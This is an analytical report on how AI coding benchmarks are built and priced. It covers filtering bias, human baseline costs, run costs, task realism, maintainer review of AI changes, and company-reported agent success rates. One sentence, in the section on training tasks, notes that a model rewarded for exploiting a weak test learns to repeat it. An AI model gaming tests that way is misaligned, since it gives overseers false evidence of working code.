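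Burnham's contributors each write their own program to verify solutions to their problem. Some used AI for this, and Burnham's impression is that it sped up the work moderately.

### Tasks for training and tasks for measurement

Most automatic pipelines make tasks for training, where builders can accept faults that would be serious in a benchmark. If 5% of 50,000 training tasks are impossible, the model wastes some attempts but still learns from the rest. In a benchmark, the same fault rate limits the highest possible score to 95%. If the impossible tasks are concentrated among the longest ones, they also hide progress on long tasks, which is what the builder wanted to measure.

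In training, faults that let wrong work pass are more serious than faults that make a task impossible, because a model rewarded for exploiting a weak test learns to do it again.

The ideal difficulty also differs. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce what the better ones did. If p is the chance of success, the spread between attempts is greatest when

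$$p(1-p)$$

is greatest, which is at p = 0.5. A task the model always passes or always fails gives it nothing to compare. A benchmark builder has more use for tasks that every current model fails, as long as people have shown that they are possible, because later models may solve them.

The price of a task depends heavily on how much selection follows its construction. daVinci-Env spent about $20 on each environment it built. Including trial runs and selection, the cost was about $163 for each environment judged worth using. The pipeline started from real pull requests, so its costs aren't directly comparable with SWE-smith's three cents. Still, a low price per generated task can be misleading, since four in five of the daVinci-Env environments did not make the final set.

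### Setting the difficulty

Neither people nor models seem able to tell how hard a task is by reading it. Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but agents had mastered many of its early tasks before the benchmark was released. SWE-Marathon had to run agents on each candidate task to find out how hard it was.

Burnham recommends that builders give a promising task to a coding agent and see how far it gets before they build anything elaborate. If half a day of serious effort still doesn't produce a good result, the task can probably be made into a benchmark.

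A trial run shows how hard a task is for the agent that attempts it, but not how long it would take a person. One of the hardest MirrorCode tasks that agents could complete at the time was to rebuild a converter for CommonMark, a precise definition of the text format Markdown. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guessed that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, but called the guess extremely speculative.

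Trial runs can also make tasks look harder than they are when builders keep only the ones a model fails. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. The builder runs it once and keeps the 100 or so tasks that it failed, so its score on that set is 0%. On a rerun, the expected score is 50%, because the tasks are no harder than the ones the builder threw away. Requiring three failures in a row would leave about 25 tasks, and the model would still solve about half of them on the next run.

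Real tasks vary more than this, so filtering does find some hard ones. If p is the model's chance of solving a given task and the builder keeps only tasks it has failed k times, the expected score on a rerun is

$$\frac{\sum p(1-p)^k}{\sum (1-p)^k}$$

with both sums taken over all the candidate tasks. The bottom line counts the tasks that survive the filter, and the top line counts those that the model then solves.

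METR's GPT-5 results suggest a plausible mix of tasks that an agent always solves, never solves and sometimes solves, in roughly equal numbers. With 100 of each, and a 50% chance of success on those it sometimes solves, the filter works like this:

| Failures required | Tasks kept | Score in the filtering runs | Expected score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 150 | 0% | 17% |
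| 3 | About 113 | 0% | 6% |

A builder who published the filtering runs would report 0% in both filtered cases, and the next model would look like a breakthrough even if it were no better. Discarding those runs and testing every model again avoids this.

Even with fresh runs, the comparison between models is unfair, because the filter also selects for the weaknesses of the model that did the filtering. The three models that tied for first on Senior SWE-Bench each solved 33 of its 100 tasks, but Snorkel AI's counts imply that each pair had, on average, only 19 solved tasks in common. If Snorkel AI had kept only the tasks that one of the three failed, 67 would have remained. That model would have scored zero, and the other two would have solved an average of 14, or 21%.

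Some of that gap would come from luck and shrink on a rerun, but any lasting difference in strengths would remain. A builder can reduce the problem by filtering with models from several developers, and can also state which models did the filtering so that readers can discount those models' scores.

### Reviewing quality

AI can run the reference solution, look for shortcuts and search for requirements that the instructions omit. These checks remove many bad tasks with little effort, but they don't establish that a task is worth including. In METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Reviewing a task also requires judging quality without an answer key, though philosophy is very different from software.

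Many mathematicians can write problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems and has acknowledged that this limits how fast the collection can grow.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, spread that work among experts, who reviewed questions and tried to answer those from other fields. This let chemists confirm that their questions were hard for physicists. Burnham credits this expensive process with helping the benchmark stay useful for about two years. An equivalent review of a week-long software task would take another engineer a week, so builders have a strong incentive to let agents do most of it.

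### How much faster do builders work?

When Burnham asked how much AI had sped up the work, Adamczewski reluctantly guessed that it had doubled the speed, but was very uncertain and noted that people estimate this badly. Burnham gave broadly similar answers but emphasized ideas more. The difference probably reflects the two projects. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode and thought that three engineers would have finished it much sooner, so faster engineering helped directly. It would have helped Burnham less with the mathematics problems, because he would mostly still have been waiting for ideas.

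A six-month project might consist of two months of finding ideas and reviewing tasks, and four months of engineering. If AI doubles the speed of the engineering alone, the project takes four months, which is 1.5 times as fast. Even if the engineering were instant, the project would still take two months.

Readers have good reason to treat the doubling as an impression. METR's earlier trials found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. Its newer data suggest that later tools speed developers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February now calls that trial method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is hard to define.

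A newer design avoids part of this problem. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

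That figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the difference between working with AI and working without it. The task is also unusually easy to score, because anyone can time a script. To run the same trial on benchmark building, METR would have to give each participant the same brief. Reviewers would then have to judge the finished tasks without knowing which model had helped, and this would be the slow part.

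### Does an AI author bias the benchmark?

AI-written benchmarks may drift towards work that is easy to specify and check. SWE-smith is limited to such work by design, because it accepts only bugs that break an existing test. METR's March–June report found agents strongest at work such as reimplementation and optimisation, where progress is easy to verify, and significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgement. A benchmark made only of easily checked work would therefore tend to overstate what agents can do on other work.

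AI authorship is probably not the main reason that tasks favour work that can be checked automatically. Automatic grading pushes human authors towards such work too. People came up with MirrorCode, and people wrote SWE-Marathon's tasks and selected them for strong verifiers. AI adds volume, because a pipeline can produce thousands of checkable tasks while someone is still working out how to grade one that requires judgement.

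The author and the solver may also miss the same cases. A model whose code doesn't handle a list being assigned to itself may also leave that case out of its tests, so the faulty code would pass. The AtCoder audit provides some indirect evidence of this. Codex alone missed 35% of the faulty submissions that five agents found between them, so one AI author evidently misses faults that others catch.

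That audit doesn't show that a model's tests are especially likely to miss the same model's mistakes, because contest entrants wrote the code. To find out, researchers could have two models each write solutions and tests, then check whether each model's tests miss more bugs in its own solutions than in the other model's. TestJack's results on DeepSWE's human-written tests show that human authors have blind spots too. Using several authors makes sense in either case.

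Models from the same family as the one that wrote the task might also have an advantage, perhaps because the instructions use familiar phrasing or the tests suit their habits. ProgramBench shows no clear sign of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to build it and Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch, but Opus 4.7 might also have led on tests built without Claude's help. The first model to complete a task was GPT-5.5, which comes from another developer.

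A builder can separate ability from a home advantage by having two models write tasks and testing both models on both sets. These scores are invented:

| | Model A's score | Model B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks by model A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Tasks by model B | 54% | 52% | 2 points |

If both models gain the same advantage from writing the tasks, model A is really 6 points better, the average of the two leads. Authorship shifts the gap by 4 points in favor of whichever model wrote the tasks. If model A had written all the tasks, a reader could not tell those 4 points from skill.

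## What does a long task cost, and which costs does AI reduce?

A builder pays for six things in a long task: the idea and instructions, the environment, the reference solution and verifier, the human baseline, the quality review, and the model runs. AI has made environments and verifiers much cheaper, but it has barely reduced the cost of the human baseline, which can exceed all the other costs combined.

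### From the idea to a finished task

Writing the task itself can be quick. One person who contributed a task of about 20 hours to METR made it in less than 20 hours. Most of the contributor's effort went into meeting METR's format requirements and recruiting and managing a tester. In *Bounty*, a call for contributions, METR said it wanted tasks that would cost at least $1,000, and ideally more than $5,000, to hire a contractor to complete. A builder who wants to time several people pays that amount for each of them.

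If a project fits in one container, an agent can build its environment for between a few cents and about $20. A task with several connected services still needs an engineer to finish the setup, and the engineer's first hour costs more than all the agent's work.

Verifiers are harder to price because tests are cheap to draft but expensive to check for mistakes. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If we assume that each review took two hours at $100 an hour, the engineers' time cost $286,000, or $1,000 per flagged task.

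### The price of timing people

The professionals who timed METR's original tasks worked a total of 2,529 hours. An older METR job advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gave METR's minimum rate as $50 an hour. At $50 to $100 an hour, the professionals' time would cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses.

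Staff time is an additional cost. A commenter in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that collecting baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and noted that the set was still incomplete.

The cost of baselining one task depends on how many successful attempts the builder wants (n), the task's length in hours (h), the hourly wage (w) and the share of attempts that succeed (q). If failed attempts run to full length, the expected cost is

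$$\text{cost} = \frac{n \, h \, w}{q}$$

Suppose a builder wants three successful baselines of a 40-hour task, pays $100 an hour and expects half of the attempts to succeed. That takes six attempts on average, or 240 hours, and costs $24,000. The cost would be $18,000 if people who fail give up halfway through, or $48,000 if every attempt takes the full 40 hours but only a quarter succeed.

With the original assumptions, the cost grows in step with the length of the task:

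| Length of task | Cost of three successful baselines |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | $4,800 |
| 40 hours | $24,000 |
| 160 hours | $96,000 |
| 400 hours | $240,000 |

Baselining SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks this way, at their estimated 40 to 400 hours each, would cost between $480,000 and $4.8 million.

Recruiting programmers may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, but also doubts that METR could find experienced programmers to attempt one, since many would have to leave their jobs to free up several weeks.

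These costs also affect which tasks builders choose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because this makes human baselines cheaper. Baselines cost more when one slip in the thirtieth hour ruins an attempt, because q falls and the builder pays for many more long failures.

### Estimating the length instead

Builders usually avoid this expense by estimating how long a task takes a person. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and for six of the 14 in its earlier set. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates or on the time people took to test the task for faults.

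The estimates are rough. In a forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. Barry's note for METR put 80% of estimates within a factor of four of a task's true length. The second-hand 60% figure still looks believable, because measured times have errors too, since two skilled people can take very different times on the same task. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the figures in the note imply that about 57% of estimates would fall within a factor of three of one person's time, and about 62% within a factor of three of two people's average time.

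Random errors of this size affect a time horizon less than one might expect because they partly cancel across tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by only 14%. Adding tasks had a much larger effect on the intervals. On METR's original set, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. After METR enlarged the set by a third and more than doubled the number of long tasks, the ratio fell to 2.3, even though most of the long tasks had only estimated human times.

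When few long tasks are available, a single one can greatly change the estimate for a model. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. A builder with $24,000 would therefore often learn more by making another long task and roughly estimating its length than by timing an existing one precisely.

Errors in the same direction are more serious, because adding tasks does not cancel them. If experts underestimate every long project, every horizon based on those estimates will be too short. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the measured pace of progress as well as the horizons. ErnestScribbler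 could not test this without more data from METR.

Builders can look for a shared error in the experts' estimates by timing people on a few of the long tasks. If people consistently take twice as long as the experts predicted, the other estimates are probably too low as well. METR's five measured long tasks can be used this way, but five is few when individual estimates are so often wrong by a factor of three.

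By November 2026, METR had a newer, harder set of tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues used both difficulty estimates and human baselines. They also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, where the models usually matched or beat the people. Direct comparison is useful for long tasks because an evaluator doesn't need to know how long a perfect solution would take. For example, a person and an agent can each spend a day speeding up the same program, and the evaluator can compare the results.

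AI can also estimate how long tasks take humans. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the time-horizon method to a machine-learning benchmark using a language model's estimates. A single curve fits its data well, but this doesn't show that the estimates are right. If the model had halved every estimate, the curve would fit equally well and every horizon would be half as long.

### Can anyone still collect a baseline without AI?

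The human times in a time horizon are meant to measure unaided work, and fewer developers now want to work that way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many more developers than before declined to join METR's second productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which Becker and colleagues believe affected who joined. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many developers would have worked without AI at the old rate.

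A baseliner might be easier to persuade to work without AI. Developers in the experiment had their own projects to finish, and working without AI would delay them. A contractor paid by the hour for an invented task loses nothing by working slowly. But *Tracking Difficulty with Feature Portfolios*, an essay from the group Fulcrum, reports that it wasn't possible to get human baselines for MirrorCode, and that people are generally reluctant to do long software tasks without AI.

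A builder who pays well can probably still find people to complete a task of a few hours without AI as a baseline, but may already be unable to find them for tasks that take weeks. The people who agree may also be unrepresentative. Some will never have taken to AI tools, and others may have used agents for so long that they are slower without them than they once were.

Letting baseliners use AI would make recruitment easier, but it would change what the baseline measures. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that RE-Bench's baseliners could already use language models, which probably shortened their times and so lowered METR's time-horizon estimates.

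The effect of AI help depends on the model. In METR's fine-tuning pilot, the same work was in effect an eight-hour task with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 4.4-hour task with Claude Fable 5. An evaluator who replaced the older times with the newer ones would report a shorter horizon for an agent that had not changed.

An assisted baseline is an even weaker measure of human effort when an agent can do the task alone. A person timed on gotree, for example, could give the job to Claude Opus 4.7 and check the result the next day, spending perhaps an hour of active time on what would otherwise be weeks of work.

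Fulcrum's essay proposes measuring cost instead of time. The evaluator multiplies the person's hours by an hourly rate and adds the cost of running the AI. Baseliners can then use agents as they normally would, several people can share a long task, and an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's. On this measure, gotree might cost $351, with $251 for the agent and $100 for an hour of checking.

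One drawback of the measure, which the essay acknowledges, is that AI work of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. The essay suggests keeping dated collections of tasks, such as one priced in mid-2026 and another in early 2027. It is also unclear how well combined cost would predict difficulty. According to the same essay, the prices clients paid for the real freelance jobs in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the jobs were for AI. The price of a job isn't the same as the cost of doing it, but evaluators would still need to test the new measure before relying on it.

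Experts can still estimate how long a job would take without AI, even if nobody will do it that way. But they learned to judge this by working without AI, and their estimates may get worse as that experience gets older.

### What model runs cost

The gotree attempt took 14 hours and cost $251, according to Epoch AI. Another MirrorCode attempt, on one of the largest programs, ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks to complete the gotree task. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, at least 30 times as much as the agent's run.

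But evaluators pay for new runs with every model, whereas a builder measures how long people take only once. MirrorCode's public leaderboard has 30 tasks, made from 15 programs, generally in two languages each, and allows three attempts at each task. If each of the 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $22,600.

Many evaluators avoid such costs by limiting how much an agent can spend. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* repeats the MirrorCode builders' point that other software benchmarks often stop at $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have ended the gotree attempt after only 4% of what it eventually spent. The score would have been a useful measure of what the agent could do for $10, but little evidence of whether it could rebuild gotree.

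*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains 112 tasks made up of more than 5,300 separately testable pieces of development, many of which depend on earlier ones. Running the whole benchmark once can cost $11,354, or about $101 per task, according to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Their study tested three coding agents, each with and without sub-agents (helpers that an agent creates to work on parts of a task at the same time). This required six passes, so they ran only a quarter of the tasks in LoopsBench and the other long benchmarks they used. The 2,124 runs still cost $20,780. Sampling also makes the scores less certain. For an agent that solves half of its tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with all 112 LoopsBench tasks and 9 points with a sample of 28.

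The study also shows that the scaffold's settings affect cost. Using sub-agents multiplied average token use by 1.41 to 3.31. The extra tokens sometimes helped, as on NL2Repo, where agents build a project from a written description. OpenAI's Codex used 2.8 times as many tokens there, and its success rate rose from 34.6% to 57.7%. But on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% even though it used twice as many tokens.

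In one failed attempt to rebuild seqtk, Kimi Code's main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. The 40-minute limit expired with 18 still working. The main agent never combined or tested their code, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate held for MirrorCode, a result that costs $2,600 today would cost $200 in a year.

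Evaluators get only part of that saving because they mostly want to test the newest models, which are not reliably cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that on MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Stronger models also need longer tasks to test them, so the cost of evaluating the newest models may not fall, even though repeating an old evaluation gets cheaper every year.

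### Why faster authoring doesn't cut the total in proportion

Suppose that AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − a and the faster part now takes a/s. The total speed-up is therefore

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI makes 60% of the work five times faster, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.12, or 0.52, of the original time, which makes it 1.9 times faster. This is close to the twofold speed-up that Epoch AI's builders guessed for their own work. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the job would be only 2.5 times faster.

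The same formula works for money. The figures below are invented, for a 40-hour task whose length the builder estimates. AI cuts the cost of the environment, reference solution and verifier to a fifth:

| Part of the bill | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and instructions | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Environment | $2,000 | $400 |
| Reference solution and verifier | $7,000 | $1,400 |
| Expert estimate of length | $500 | $500 |
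| Quality review | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Trial runs with models | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $15,000 | $7,800 |

The parts that AI speeds up make up 60% of the original bill, so the total falls by a factor of 1.9. If the builder replaces the $500 estimate with $24,000 of human baselines, the total is $38,500 without AI and $31,300 with it. AI still saves $7,200, but the total falls by a factor of only 1.2. AI therefore reduces costs by a much larger proportion for builders who skip human baselines.

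The table holds the cost of ideas and review constant, which is roughly what builders' experience suggests. But review could easily become more expensive, because someone has to check the work that AI drafts. If that added $1,500, the total with AI would be $9,300, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to 1.6.

Spending on trial runs can also grow, because cheap drafting encourages builders to produce more candidates than they need. Testing one candidate with three agents, three times each, costs about $900 at LoopsBench's average price per task. If the builder rejects four out of five candidates, as happened with daVinci-Env's environments, trial runs cost $4,500 for each task kept. That is more than half of the $7,200 that AI saved in the example.

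## How closely do these tasks resemble real software work?

An agent that can finish a three-week benchmark task may still struggle with an afternoon's work at a company, because ordinary jobs are seldom self-contained and seldom come with complete instructions. Benchmark builders favour tasks with both properties because they are easier to grade and cheaper to baseline.

### Five kinds of realism

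People may call a task unrealistic because the work is unusual, the instructions are too complete, the task needs no background knowledge, it involves nobody else, or nobody will have to maintain the result. A task can be realistic in some of these ways and not in others.

The table compares rebuilding gotree for MirrorCode with an invented request from a manager at an online shop: "Big customers say the order export is too slow. Can you fix it before Thursday's release?" The scores are rough judgements, from 0 (unlike ordinary work) to 2 (typical of it).

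| | Rebuild gotree | Speed up the order export |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | 0: developers rarely rebuild a program they can't read | 2: slow features are a routine complaint |
| Incomplete instructions | 0: running the original settles most questions | 2: "big" and "too slow" have no stated meaning |
| Prior context | 0: the agent gets everything it needs | 2: someone has to know which customers rely on the export's format |
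| Other people | 0: there is nobody to ask | 1: the manager can answer questions, and a colleague approves the change |
| Maintainable result | 0: the verifier never looks at the code's quality | 2: colleagues will have to modify it later |

Making a task longer does not make it more realistic. The gotree task would take an engineer weeks and the export might take an afternoon, but the gotree task scores zero throughout.

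On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski described MirrorCode as a way to learn whether AI can build any software that people specify very precisely. He did not design it to imitate a normal job. Success on gotree is good evidence about that question, but weaker evidence about the order export, where the hard part may be finding out what the customers want. Burnham made a similar point about GPQA, saying that models that do well on it can probably answer other questions of the same kind, but that a scientist's job involves more than that.

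Other benchmarks are realistic only in some ways. SWE-bench Pro uses changes that real projects needed, but gives the agent the interface. Senior SWE-Bench leaves more unspecified, but the agent has no colleague to ask. In SlopCodeBench, the agent has to build on its own earlier code, but the benchmark's builders invented the specifications.

Whether the work is typical also matters because AI developers train on some kinds of work more than others. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks in the length range that mattered at the time were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has said it targets these skills, and a developer can buy similar training tasks from suppliers. This is a good reason to expect that gains on METR's tasks may not fully carry over to other work, but the post does not measure the gap.

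### Do agents do worse on messy tasks?

Kwa and colleagues listed ways their tasks differ from real work, and Nathan Witkin quotes the list in an essay in Transformer. A program scores every task, and no task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, whereas a developer's colleagues may be editing the same code.

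The researchers expanded the list into 16 "messiness factors" and scored each task that takes people a minute or more. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict.

Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% figure reflects both length and messiness. The figure is also for models from early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that success had improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves. Messiness therefore lowered success rates without visibly slowing progress, at least up to a messiness score of 8. Their data can't show whether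 this holds for a job that would score 12.

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, including the evaluation designs that its staff did not find useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards such tests, Newsroom America reports. He was not surprised that models do worse on them.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR has also graded the same work in two ways. In August 2025, it gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. A person then read each submission to judge whether the project could accept it as it stood, and none was ready. Common problems were too few new tests, missing documentation, and code that did not follow the project's formatting or quality standards.

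METR estimated that a submission that passed the tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task. So the agent had saved some work even though its holistic score was zero. With only 18 tasks and one early-2025 model, the study is weak evidence of how large the gap is today. METR still cites the drop as one reason an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a job.

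A larger METR study from March 2026 used SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one. Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with anyone's code, so they also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these human fixes.

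METR treated that 68% as a perfect score, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They rejected some over code quality and others for faults that the tests had missed.

These rejections don't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had no chance to read the reviewer's comments and try again, as a human contributor normally would. One round of feedback might have fixed some of the problems. But a SWE-bench score still considerably overstates the share of issues an agent can close without help.

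ViBench 2.0 shows a similar gap for whole applications. *Partial Routing* describes the criterion as whether the application works when users click around. The strongest models pass up to 98% of the test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

Both figures can be true because a product works completely only if every plan passes. If a model passed each plan with probability 98%, and failures were independent, a product with 21 plans would work completely 65% of the time (0.98²¹). A product with a broken checkout is of little use to a customer who needs to pay, even if the other 20 features work. The higher figure is useful for comparing models, but the lower one is closer to what a customer wants to know.

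Small studies find the same kind of fault when people ask for changes to an application. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial application builder. Each system made four applications, such as a shop with promotional codes, in four stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the code and a modified feature. The researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected and checked every stage by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, at least one in every application and every system.

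Maintainability is harder to test because bad code causes problems later. Adamczewski recalled an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents build a C compiler, spending up to about $20,000 on computing. Adamczewski's impression was that Carlini stopped when progress stalled and attempts to make the compiler faster began to introduce bugs. A benchmark that graded the compiler only once would not have detected these problems.

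### What companies report about their own work

AI companies can see how agents do on work that people wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier read their sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so even these data probably overrepresent work with a clear result.

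OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A follow-up in November gave success rates for agents working without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

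The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length, so a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide differences between kinds of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

OpenAI warned that better models may not be the only reason for the rise, because researchers may also have changed the tasks they give to agents. Other data suggest that people's requests are changing quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. This measure counts submitted tasks whether or not Codex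 finished them.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that these company figures contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that, for the same models, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

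OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
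| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes for October is close to Naam's 12, so the low figure for OpenAI is plausible. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is far below the length of the shortest tasks measured, which take two hours. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be under 10 minutes.

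Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. The calculation supports this at 80% success, where the horizon hardly moved. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 3.6 months, which is only moderately faster.

The 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison looks too high. Naam inferred it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than taking it from METR's measurements. In November, METR's longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that still holds, the best public model has an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times Naam's 12 minutes. That range includes Naam's same-model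 ratio of 33 and is far below the ratio of 133 that 26.7 hours implies. At 50% success, the comparison is 27 hours to 2.2 hours, a ratio of about 12.

A twelvefold gap is still large, but METR and OpenAI may be measuring hours differently. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take 10 to 36 hours by METR's measure. That could explain most of the twelvefold gap and a good part of the larger one at 80%. However, the 5-to-18 range comes from only a few issues, and the classifier's estimates may assume someone less expert.

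METR and OpenAI also count failures differently. An agent in METR's tests gets complete instructions and works alone. A researcher at OpenAI can send a vague request and clarify it later, but the November figures then don't count the task as completed without help. Many of those tasks may still have produced useful work.

Some real requests are also impossible, because the idea is wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. Benchmark builders remove such tasks. If 15% of requests failed for reasons unrelated to their length, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall, which it could do only on very short tasks. A modest number of impossible requests can therefore shorten the 80% horizon sharply and the 50% horizon much less. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections answered in an addendum to the essay.

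Naam also replies to the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Public data can't settle this, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. That figure measures the speed of progress on such tasks, not how long a real job Claude can finish.

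Naam and METR both rightly warn against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at a company. The data are much weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers. To find out how much of the gap is real, a company could time newcomers on a sample of its internal tasks, then give agents the same tasks and written instructions.

### Making tasks more realistic

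One way to close the gap is to start from work that somebody needed. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes turning researchers' actual work into repeatable tasks that models grade. For example, if a researcher asks an agent why a training run suddenly got worse, a builder could save the researcher's exact request, along with the code and logs as they were at the time, and give them to later models.

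Such a task keeps the vague wording and the untidy files, but the builder can't save what the researcher remembered from last month's experiments. The right result may also be an explanation, which no test can check, so a judge has to decide whether a different explanation is also good. The judge may prefer a confident, well-written answer to a correct one. If the judge sees the researcher's conclusion, it may mark down an agent that found a better one.

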